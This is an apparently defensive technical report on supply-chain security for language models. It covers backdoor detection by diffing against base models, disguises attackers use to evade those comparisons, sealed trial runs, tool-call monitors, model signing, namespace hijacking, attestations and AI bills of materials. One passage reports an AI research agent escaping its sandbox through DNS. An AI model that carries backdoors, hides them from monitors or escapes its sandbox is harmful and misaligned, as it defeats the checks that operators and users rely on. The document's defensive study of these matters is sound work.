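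The same method found none of 48 backdoored adapters. This is a serious gap because the JFrog backdoor was an adapter. Bulut got better results by running the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listing the words that the fine-tuned model had become more likely to use. With this list, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters, even though none of the tasks contained the trigger. A backdoor often slightly changes a model's answers to ordinary inputs, and a reviewer can look for those changes by comparing the model with its base.

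All of these results come from a very small model, with 270 million parameters, and an attacker who wasn't trying to avoid the test. When the backdoor changed a single character of the web address, the weight comparison detected none of 12 backdoored models.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, studied cases where the attacker does try. They ran several comparison methods on the same backdoored versions of a four-billion-parameter model. Their best method, which compares weights, ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for and a real reviewer wouldn't, so this result isn't a detection rate.

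They then disguised the backdoors in two ways. Training the model to act like its base on ordinary inputs hid the backdoor from comparisons of answers and internal activity, but hardly affected the comparison of weights. Changing how the weights stored the backdoor hid it from the comparison of weights, but hardly affected the other two. No single method worked against both disguises, so a team should use at least two different kinds of comparison, although an attacker who combines the disguises might still avoid detection.

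The weights can sometimes point to the trigger as well. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models without running the models, though the method did worse when the attacker had trained the model to resist it. Using a similar method, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a phrase ranked just as high in a model that had seen it in training but had no backdoor. A phrase found this way is therefore only a lead, and the next step is to put it in a prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

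### Watching for triggers in use

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the base model to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then measures how strongly each input activates them. After processing enough ordinary traffic to establish the normal range, the method flags any input outside that range.

They tested it on nine kinds of backdoored model. It flagged between 93 and 100% of the responses to prompts with a trigger in eight of them, but only 67% in the ninth, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in ordinary traffic. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary inputs.

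These figures are about inputs, so they don't show how often the method would identify a backdoored model at staging. If none of the staging prompts contains the trigger, the method has nothing to flag. It is more useful as a monitor after deployment, where it could catch the attacker's first attempt.

Probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, may work on one backdoor but not another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in Anthropic's models. But Zhong and Raghunathan couldn't separate the two cleanly when they tried similar probes on a different backdoored model.

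### When the base is missing or wrong

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, without the base model. With the base model, it had caught nearly every triggered prompt on five backdoored models. Without it, the method still caught every triggered response on two of them, but only 45%, 43% and 7% on the other three, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Flagging inputs at random at that rate would have caught about 10% of triggered responses, more than the method caught on the worst model.

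Other tools have the same problem. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) skips its weight comparison if no reference weights are available. And a team may not know which base to use. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the base-model tags on model-sharing sites are optional as well as unverified. (A later section explains how to test them.)

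The base model also has to be clean. If it already contains the backdoor, both models have it, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

| Method | What it needs | What it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | 36 of 41 fixed-reply models, 5 of 6 insecure-code models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Weight comparison (Bulut) | The base and a description of the intended change | 40 of 47 full models, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 clean full models |
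| Input monitor (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The base and a supply of ordinary inputs | 93–100% of triggered responses in eight set-ups, 67% in the ninth | Under 1% of ordinary inputs |

The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In most of these tests, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, using known techniques. A staging gate would probably do worse against an attacker who had read the same papers.

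### Trial runs without a network

The team can also run the model in a sealed copy of its production environment and see what it does. This could catch backdoors that depend on the model's surroundings, like the one from JFrog, but it wouldn't find a secret phrase.

The trial has to include the tools, because the JFrog model does nothing suspicious without a command tool. With one, it issued its command even when the network was completely off. The command failed and no secret got out, but a log of the model's tool calls would have shown the attempt. The log is easier to interpret if the base model does the same tasks for comparison. In one of the researchers' conversations, the user asked for the capital of France, which doesn't require running a command.

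Cutting off the network has to include DNS. Haryati and Zychlinski describe an OpenAI research agent that had no malicious training but found a way out of its sandbox through DNS in 2026. If the model can't run without DNS, the team can allow lookups only for approved names. In the JFrog tests, this kept the secret from reaching the attacker, and the refused requests appeared in the log.

A reasonable trial for the e-mail company would use the real tools and prompts, fake passwords and customer records, and several dates, including future ones. It would test later messages in a conversation as well as the first. A monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs could do most of the review. Haryati and Zychlinski report that such a monitor caught every tested instance of the SilentCall backdoor, with a false-alarm rate of 1.73%.

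The company can keep that monitor running after deployment, when triggers it didn't think of may appear. It can also limit the damage by keeping access keys out of the agent's environment and by not giving the agent a command tool, which a program that answers e-mails has little need for.

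## Hashes and signatures on models

Behavioural tests leave a lot of doubt about a model. A user can much more easily check whether its files are the ones the publisher released, provided the publisher signed them and the user knows whose signature to expect.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced the first stable version of the foundation's signing tool, which handles models of any format and size.

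### How OMS works

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the process in detail.

1. *Hash every file.* The publisher's software computes a digest of the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and everything else in the model's folder. To save time, it can hash several files at once and split very large files into portions.
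2. *List the digests in a manifest.* The manifest pairs each file with its digest. The software puts the list in a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same list. It can also compute a root digest, a single value that stands for the whole model.
3. *Sign the manifest.* The software writes the manifest as a statement in a format called in-toto, signs it, and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope.
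4. *Publish the bundle.* The envelope goes into a separate file, along with the certificate or key information needed to check the signature. The model files themselves don't change, so the method works with any format.
5. *Verify before loading.* The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes verification fail.

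Signing one manifest that covers every file in a release prevents an attacker from combining the weights from one release with the configuration from another. If publishers signed each file separately, every signature in that combination would still be valid, and users would have to fetch and check many signatures.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. A second signature at publication is still worthwhile because it shows who approved the release. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature every time someone uses the model, including when they choose it for an application or as the starting point for another model.

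### One changed configuration file

Suppose the e-mail company downloads a base model with three files, and somebody has changed one setting in the configuration file since the publisher signed it. (The digests below are invented and shortened.)

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` (weights) | 4f9a… | 4f9a… | Match |
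| `config.json` (configuration) | b27c… | 91e0… | Mismatch |
| `tokenizer.json` (tokenizer) | d835… | d835… | Match |

The digest of `config.json` doesn't match the signed one, so the company's software should refuse to load the model. If the publisher had signed only the weights, the signed digest would have matched and the software would have loaded the model with the altered configuration. In the transformers flaw described earlier, one field in the configuration file was enough to make the library download and run an attacker's code.

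The attacker could try to hide the change by putting the new digest in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature wouldn't match the manifest. The attacker could then sign the new manifest with another key. That signature would be valid, but the attack would work only if the company didn't check who signed.

The attacker could also leave all three files alone and add a fourth, such as a Python script. Every digest on the list would still match, so the verifier has to reject files that aren't on the list. CoSAI suggests that hubs do the same. Or the attacker could supply an older version of the model that has a known flaw, together with its original signature. The signature and digests would be valid, so only a team that had recorded the root digest of the version it wanted would notice the swap.

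### Fixed keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign. The manifest and bundle are much the same with each method, but the method determines which secrets the publisher has to protect and what the user needs to know in advance.

| Method | What the publisher has to protect | What the user needs in advance | If an attacker steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key pair | A private key, often for years | The public key | The attacker can sign anything until users stop trusting the key |
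| Certificate | A private key that an authority has certified | The authority's certificate and the publisher's name | The authority can revoke the certificate, but users have to check for that |
| Sigstore | A login account or the identity of a build pipeline | That identity and the service that vouches for it | The attacker can sign until the publisher regains control, but the signatures appear in a public log |

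A fixed key is the simplest way to sign a model. Certificates suit large companies, which often have an internal authority that certifies keys for staff and systems. Both methods require the publisher to keep a long-lived secret that can leak, as LiteLLM's keys and tokens did.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how publishers can sign models without long-lived keys. The person or training pipeline proves its identity through a login provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new signing key. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher stores proof of the log entry with the model. Users can still check the signature years later, because the log shows that the publisher made it while the certificate was valid.

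Sigstore recommends this as the default. An insider with access to the right account can still sign a model, and the signature will pass verification. The log makes that signature public, but the company will discover it only if somebody there is watching the log. Sigstore's argument that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore a little too strong. The log also gives little warning if an attacker takes over the genuine pipeline, because the malicious release looks like any other entry.

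A company may also not want to use a public log for internal models, because outsiders could see when it signs something and under which account. It may prefer to sign with its own keys or certificates.

### Whose signature to expect

Anyone can sign a model. An attacker can create a key in seconds, or log in to Sigstore with a new email address, and produce a valid signature. Checking only that a signature is valid therefore provides almost no protection.

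To check a signature made with a fixed key, the user needs the publisher's public key beforehand. With Sigstore, the user needs to know the signer's expected identity and login provider, and the verification command requires both. The provider matters because an identity is only as reliable as the service that confirms it. If the e-mail company expects an address confirmed by Google, it shouldn't accept the same address from a provider that lets people enter any address they like.

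The company has to get this information from somewhere other than the download. It might find the signer's identity in the publisher's documentation, check it against earlier releases and add it to a list of approved signers. This takes some work for each new publisher but very little for each new model.

CoSAI advises checking the signer against the company's policy before checking the files. This saves time because the software can reject an unknown signer before hashing 100 gigabytes of weights. If a trusted publisher later turns out to have signed something false, the company can remove that publisher from its list of trusted signers.

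### A name is not an identity

Many teams rely on the publisher's name on the hub instead. On Hugging Face, a model's address is the publisher's account name followed by the model's name. Software usually downloads the model by that address alone, even though control of the account can pass to someone else.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. An attacker who does so can recreate the old models' addresses and put malicious files there. Any program that still uses an old address will download the attacker's version.

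If the publisher deletes its account without moving its models, downloads fail for a while and users may notice. Users are less likely to notice if the publisher has moved its models to a new account, perhaps after another company bought it, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If the publisher later deletes the old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model without seeing an error.

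Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers no longer existed. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and deployed it through the cloud service. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, which on Vertex AI was a container with limited permissions and on Azure gave them initial access to the customer's cloud account. They removed the code afterwards.

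They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that anyone could claim. Some references were in default settings and example notebooks, which security reviewers might not check. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, also offered several affected models, so a user could receive an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face.

After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. But the underlying problem remained when the researchers published in September. They recommend pinning a model to a specific commit, which an attacker's new repository wouldn't contain, so the download would fail. Keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage is safer because the company then doesn't rely on the model's name on the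 hub.

Signatures help only if the signer's identity is harder to take over than the account name. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed models automatically at upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub, so publishers didn't have to do anything new. But if a hub identified signers only by account name and let people reuse old names, an attacker who registered an abandoned name could sign as the original publisher. A hub that signs this way should either never reassign names or identify signers by a permanent account number. E-mail addresses have a similar weakness if the publisher lets its domain expire, as the owners of many websites in the image datasets did.

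### When the hub itself is compromised

Model hubs often show a checksum beside each file. It helps detect an incomplete download, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the hub and can replace the checksum along with the model.

A signature can still reveal tampering by a compromised hub because the hub doesn't have the publisher's private key. This protects only users who verify the signature themselves and learned from another source whose signature to expect, though CoSAI writes that signing means the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is "completely eliminated". Sigstore's plan also lets users trust the hub to verify signatures and display the result, but a compromised hub can put a "signed" label on any model.

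The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have a smaller version of the same problem. They tell users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking that signature from NVIDIA's catalogue. An attacker in control of the catalogue's server could supply all three. A team can avoid this by saving the certificate once, comparing it with a copy from another source and using the saved copy from then on.

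According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attackers reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials used by its services in July 2026, but the company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its own AI models were involved. Users who had recorded digests before the break-in could check their models for changes without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

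### What hashing costs

Checking the signature takes almost no time. Nearly all the verification time is spent on hashing, because the software has to read every byte of the model.

*Sentry* reports hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model that took up 8.6 gigabytes in the test. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a paper from Intel Labs, estimates several minutes for a model of that size, but its estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each works out at only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Hashing time depends on the hash function, the processor and how much of the work runs in parallel, but one to five minutes per 100 gigabytes is a reasonable guide.

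For the e-mail company, which brings in a few models a month, this hardly matters. It matters more to a service that starts new servers whenever traffic rises, because each server has to wait for the check before it can answer requests. Operators who are tempted to check only once can instead reduce the work by hashing only the files they will load. This is possible because a hub often offers the same model in several formats, and the manifest has a separate digest for each file.

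Sentry moves the hashing to the GPU. An ordinary hash function processes a file in order, which makes poor use of a GPU. Sentry instead divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many of them at the same time, then hashes the digests in pairs until one is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. The final digest differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file, so the publisher has to sign a digest computed the same way.

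| What the researchers measured | Speed-up over the CPU |
|---|---|
| Hashing a model, best case (SHA3, GPT2-XL) | 269 times |
| Hashing a model with SHA-256, main test GPU | 1.1 to 30 times |
| Hashing a model with SHA-256, best result on a data-centre GPU | 52 times |
| Authenticating a dataset, best case | 180 times |
| Whole data pipeline, images | Up to 27 times |
| Whole data pipeline, text | Up to 10 times |

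The SHA-256 results are more relevant to most users than the 269-fold result, because SHA-256 is the usual choice for model signatures. The gain with SHA-256 is smaller because modern processors have special instructions for it, which already made the CPU fairly fast. The comparison also favours the GPU somewhat, since the CPU version hashed the model as a single stream. Hashing several files or portions at once on the CPU, as CoSAI describes, would narrow the gap.

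Sentry needs little extra memory if it hashes the weights in place. For GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, this took 54 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 8.6 gigabytes when the weights were first copied into one continuous block. GPT2-XL is small by current standards, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

The Intel paper estimates that GPUs could cut the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but this is not a benchmark result. The paper also mentions less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can apply only to data already on the GPU, because the paper puts the connection to the GPU at 32 gigabytes per second, or about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte.

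For datasets, Sentry can combine the digests of individual items in any order, which lets it check data that the training software has shuffled. But it can compare the combined digest with the signed value only after it has processed every item, and by then the model has trained on the whole dataset once. If the check fails, the team has to discard that training, so it is better to verify the dataset before training when there is time.

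### The gap between checking and loading

Usually, a program on the CPU hashes the model file before the weights move to the GPU. Someone who can write to the disk or memory in between can replace the model after it has passed the hash check. The timing-dependent diffusers flaw was the same kind of weakness.

The Intel paper proposes hashing the weights on the GPU that will run them, which leaves an attacker much less opportunity to swap them. It lists faster hashing as available now, but proof that nobody has tampered with the check itself depends on a future secure connection between Intel's processors and the GPU. The paper's sample PyTorch code reintroduces the risk because it reads the model file once to hash it, then opens it again to load it, and an attacker could swap the file between the two reads.

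Sentry hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory, so it would detect a swap at any point before that. However, a malicious pickle file runs its code when it is loaded, so the attacker may already have the company's passwords by the time Sentry checks the weights. Sentry also checks only the weights, so it would miss the altered configuration file in the earlier example. It works best as a second check on a safetensors model, after an ordinary signature check on all the files.

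Most teams can close the gap without new hardware by copying the model to storage that the serving software can read but not change, verifying the copy there and loading it from the same place. An attacker would then need control of the storage itself, which is harder to get than write access to a shared folder.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption, having signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each signature covers the model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and related files. NVIDIA describes itself as the first major hub to do this. But users still have to set up verification themselves for models that a serving system downloads.

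NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, including models made by other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released those files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't show that they match what Meta released, because Meta didn't sign them. To establish that, a user has to compare the weights with Meta's release or trust that NVIDIA did.

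Kaggle's use of signing is less certain. OpenSSF describes it both as an integration of OMS and as an experiment with a prototype. It doesn't say how many Kaggle models are signed, and neither OpenSSF nor Sigstore has published a count for any other hub. When version 1.0 came out, signing covered only models, with datasets planned for later.

Many of the models the e-mail company wants will probably be unsigned. The company can still record the root digest when it first downloads a model, run its other checks on that copy and then sign the copy with its own key. Its servers can reject anything without that signature. This ensures that the servers run only the files the company tested, though it doesn't establish where the model came from.

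## Signed records of how a model was made

A signature on a finished model covers its files, but not the data, code and base model that went into them. To check those, a user needs attestations from the earlier steps and a way to link them.

### The parts of an attestation

Most attestations follow a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Each one has four parts:

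- *Subject:* the artifact that the statement is about, with its digest.
- *Type of claim:* a label for the kind of statement, such as a build record or a scan result, so that software knows which fields to expect.
- *Claim:* the details, for example which dataset, code and settings a training run used.
- *Signer:* the person or system whose signature covers the whole statement.

Signed model manifests use this format too. Their claim is just a list of files and digests.

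The digest prevents anyone from attaching a good scan result to a different model, and the signature reveals later edits. But Kainan and Hershman point out in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that a valid signature doesn't show that the claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. It also doesn't stop someone from deleting the attestation. A verifier therefore needs a list of expected attestations and should treat a missing one as a failure.

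### A three-step chain

With in-toto, a pipeline's owner first lists the expected steps, their order and who may sign each one. Each step then produces a signed record with the digests of all its inputs and outputs. The verifier checks the signers, the order, and that the output digest of each step matches the input digest of the next.

For the e-mail sorter, the records might look like this. (The digests are again invented and shortened.)

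| Step | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the dataset | Data team | Raw e-mails `1c55…` | Labelled dataset `7a3e…` |
| 2. Train | Training pipeline | Dataset `7a3e…`, base model `4f9a…`, training code `c810…` | Weights `e264…` |
| 3. Package the model | Release pipeline | Weights `e264…`, tokenizer `d835…` | Finished model `90bd…` |

Suppose somebody with access to the company's storage replaces the labelled dataset after step 1. The training pipeline hashes the file it receives and records `3f08…` as its input. The data team recorded `7a3e…`, so the records for steps 1 and 2 don't match. A signature on the finished model alone would not have revealed the swap, because the release pipeline did sign those files.

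The attacker could try to repair the chain, but changing `3f08…` to `7a3e…` in the training record would invalidate the pipeline's signature, and forging a new record for step 1 would require the data team's key. Poisoning the raw e-mails before step 1 is easier. No earlier record exists to compare them with, so every digest in the chain will match. An attacker who controls the training pipeline could instead train on the poisoned dataset and sign a record that lists the clean one.

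### The SLSA build levels

The value of a build record depends on how easily someone could have forged it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how well build records resist forgery. Google based it on an internal system, released it in 2021 and soon afterwards gave it to OpenSSF. A SLSA build record is an in-toto attestation. It covers the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the digests of the dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

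SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | How hard the record is to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | There is no record |
| 1 | A record of the build, possibly unsigned | Mistakes | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
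| 3 | A hardened platform that separates builds and protects the signing key | Tampering during the build | Beyond most attackers |

Level 3 makes it much harder to falsify the training record in the example. If malicious training code can read the key that signs the records, it can sign a record listing any dataset. A Level 3 platform prevents the code from reading the key, so the attacker has to find a flaw in the platform.

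A proof of concept called *SLSA for Models* generates these records for models on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. But SLSA was designed for ordinary software and fits model training less well.

A large training run can take weeks on thousands of chips, whereas an ordinary build often takes a few minutes on a disposable machine. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, an older white paper, explains that the higher levels are hard to reach because training is long, expensive and difficult to isolate. The system that writes the record also has to be outside the control of whoever starts the run, so someone would have to build shared training services that meet this condition and support AI chips.

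Long training runs also get interrupted and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained weights. An attacker who replaces a checkpoint during an interruption can alter the model without changing the dataset or the code. Google recommends signing every checkpoint when a long job runs on shared machines. Its signing library left checkpoint signing off by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them causes delays.

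People also usually can't check the record by repeating the training run. With some software, a sceptic can rebuild the package from its source and compare the digests, and SLSA accepts such a rebuild as a basis for a trustworthy record. But two training runs with the same data and code often produce slightly different weights, and therefore different digests, because chips may add numbers in a different order and the rounding differences build up. Repeating a large run also costs about as much as the original. The e-mail company could afford to repeat a short fine-tuning run and compare how the two models behave, but this wouldn't reliably expose a small change to the data.

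The biggest difference from ordinary software is that a model depends on its data as much as on its code. SLSA can list a dataset as a dependency, but someone has to decide how much detail to record. The record could be just a web address, a digest of the whole dataset, or a cryptographic structure that covers every example. The last option would let people check whether a particular document was in the training set, but it takes more work to create and more space to store.

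The pipeline also has to find out what data the training code reads. Google considered three ways to do this:

- *Log reads in the data-loading libraries.* This misses data that the code reads some other way.
- *Search the storage system's logs.* These cover every file access, but it is often hard to work out which model an access belongs to.
- *Run training in a sandbox that blocks undeclared inputs.* This is the most complete method, but every team has to use it.

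The first two are easier to adopt, but only the sandbox stops training code from using an undeclared dataset. Google adds that any of this is hard to retrofit to existing training workflows, and suggests starting with a permanent identifier for every version of every dataset and model.

The origin of the code is getting harder to record as well. Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. A build record can identify the version of the code, but not the AI session that produced it or the tools the AI used. Kainan and Hershman propose an attestation that links each code change to digests of the session logs. This design has no results from real use yet.

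### What an AI bill of materials contains

A build record describes how a system was made, while an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) lists what is in the finished system. The two main AI BOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, started as ways to list software packages and later added fields for AI. An AI BOM typically gives a model's name, version, supplier, licence, digest, architecture, training datasets, settings and known limitations. It may also link to the source code and a paper.

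The publisher declares the training datasets, and a tool that examines the finished model has no simple way to check them. The tool can, however, observe the model's digest, file format and number of parameters directly. An AI BOM that mixes declared and observed information without marking which is which can look more reliable than it is. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes kBs-aibom, a tool that marks information as declared, inferred or unresolved and points to the evidence for it.

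A tool that runs during training can hash the dataset as the training code reads it, while a tool that runs afterwards mostly has to copy the publisher's description. AIBoMGen, a research system, runs during training and signs the result.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published minimum elements for AI BOMs on 12 May. The list has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the BOM itself, the system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. These are the most relevant to the supply chain:

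- a digest of each model and the hash algorithm used
- a digest of each dataset
- each dataset's sources, collection methods, processing and labelling
- the model's lineage, such as the base model for fine-tuning
- the BOM author's signature
- the stage at which the author generated the BOM

The G7 elements supplement those for ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers the latter, followed in July. Nothing on the G7 list is mandatory, including the digests, and an author without access to the model file can enter its digest as "unknown". Lineage is part of the model's general description, but the list has no element for evidence that the stated base model is the real one. The working group warns that an AI BOM is not sufficient on its own and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

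### How complete the records are

Most public models come with too little information to fill in such a list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AI BOM for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using an open-source tool from OWASP, a software security foundation.

| Information in the AI BOM | Share of models |
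|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters (model and training settings) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a paper | 14% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. The average overstates how much publishers documented, because every model got 20 points for basic fields such as the format name and serial number, which the tool can fill in without the publisher's help.

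The zero for training information is probably too low. Seven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty for every model. Many publishers describe these things on their Hugging Face pages, so the tool most likely failed to extract them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected the results. The 39% for datasets may also be somewhat low, if the tool missed datasets that publishers mentioned only in ordinary text.

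However, the study checked only whether each field was filled in, not whether the content was true. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were converted or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. Someone who copies a model can also copy its documentation, so a high score doesn't show where the files came from.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) also note in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that publishers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about training and release to the model's files. A company that downloads a typical model therefore gets an incomplete description and no proof that the description belongs to those files.

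### C2PA manifests and Intel's Atlas

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, began as a way to record where a photo or video came from and how people had edited it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same method to models and datasets. A signed manifest lists an artifact's ingredients, each with an address and a digest. A fine-tuned model's main ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Photo files can contain the manifest, but existing dataset formats can't, so a dataset's manifest goes in a separate file.

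An adapter has the same two ingredients, but it can't run without its base model. C2PA therefore allows the manifest for an answer to list both the adapter and the base model, or only the adapter, in which case the reader has to know that a base model was also involved. Listing both is safer for a gate, because software can then check both sets of weights without special handling for adapters.

Intel Labs built a research system called Atlas on C2PA manifests to record each step in making a model automatically (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025). It has no connection with MITRE ATLAS.

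1. *Check the inputs.* A program next to the pipeline hashes every incoming dataset and model and compares the digests with known good values.
2. *Run the step in isolation.* The pipeline's code runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the machine's operator. The hardware also measures the firmware and software, so that a verifier can tell whether someone has changed them.
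3. *Sign a record.* When the step ends, Atlas signs the digests of its inputs and outputs and the details of the run, using a key created inside the protected environment.
4. *Link it to earlier records.* The new record includes the hash of the record for each input. A verifier can follow these links back as far as company policy requires.
5. *Publish it.* The record goes into a log that allows additions but no deletions or changes.

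The hardware is the main advance over an ordinary in-toto chain, because a company that rents its computers no longer has to trust the cloud provider's account of what ran on them.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training, mostly from creating manifests. Caching and parallel processing cut the time to verify records by up to half. The researchers tested fine-tuning on BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, and on models that rank search results. They don't break the overhead down by model size or length of run, so it is hard to estimate for a large training run. They also note that continuous hardware checks on every component would add significantly more overhead, and suggest running full checks only at critical stages.

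Atlas has a more serious gap in its coverage of GPUs, which do most of the computation in large-scale training. The prototype's protected environment runs on Intel CPUs. Atlas protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but proof of what happens on the GPU depends on hardware support that was still limited when the paper came out. The security analysis is also based on the design alone, and Spoczynski and colleagues don't report any attempts to attack the system. In their prototype, the same component collects and verifies the records, so a company using Atlas to check a supplier would want to run the verifier itself.

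### What a valid record proves

A signed record can show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but not that the dataset is clean. Security Boulevard's *AI needs transparency* (2023) reported that Google's security team hoped these records would help users spot a model "trained on bad data". They can do that only if somebody already knows that the data is bad.

A valid chain of attestations proves the route an artifact took, to the extent that the signers reported it honestly. Checking the chain can catch a dataset swapped between steps, a model replaced after training, or a record forged by an outsider. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the pipeline that signs the records, as in the LiteLLM release of October 2026, which Wang confirms came from the project's own pipeline.

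It also doesn't catch a false statement by someone with the authority to sign. A publisher might leave out a dataset it had no right to use, or a contractor might claim to have checked labels that nobody looked at. Spoczynski and colleagues include dishonest publishers among the threats to Atlas and argue that its log would reveal undeclared inputs. This is true of inputs that enter a monitored pipeline, but a publisher could mix a second dataset into the first before the pipeline starts and declare the result as a single dataset. The log would then contain nothing unusual.

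Some researchers hope to go further and prove how a model was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines records of which datasets a team may use with cryptographic proofs of which batches the training run used. In principle, the proofs could expose a pipeline that trained on undeclared data, but not poison in an approved dataset. The paper describes verification of training as "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

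The best reason to keep these records is that they help after something has gone wrong. If the e-mail sorter turns out to have a backdoor but its chain is intact, investigators can largely rule out a swap between the recorded steps and concentrate on the raw e-mails, the base model, the training code and the three signers. Without the records, they would have to consider anyone who could write to the company's storage while the team was building the model. The signature on a false statement also identifies who made it, which gives employees and suppliers a reason to be careful.

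As with a poisoned dataset, records make it faster to recall models built on a malicious base, because the company can search the records for `4f9a…`. Google's team made the same point about security flaws in training frameworks, where the records would show which models need retraining.

The company can do this for its own models because it controls the records, and hashing the inputs to a few fine-tuning runs takes very little work. Outside models would be much harder. If only 39% of popular models have datasets listed, a search for a poisoned dataset can't rule out the other 61%. Even a match may be uncertain, since a dataset's name without a digest doesn't show which version the publisher used.

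## Testing a model's claimed ancestry from its weights

A signed training record would show which base model a download came from, but few publishers provide one, and Hugging Face's base-model tags are optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the hub's models have no documented parent, citing the research behind *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

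*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed more than 800,000 models. About 36% had no model card (a description page), and about 35% of the remaining cards contained nothing useful about the base model. Many of the informative cards named only the original base and left out the models in between. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the actual parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that a third of models still had no card, so card coverage has improved little, if at all.

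Fortunately, the weights themselves contain evidence of where they came from.

### Why a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent

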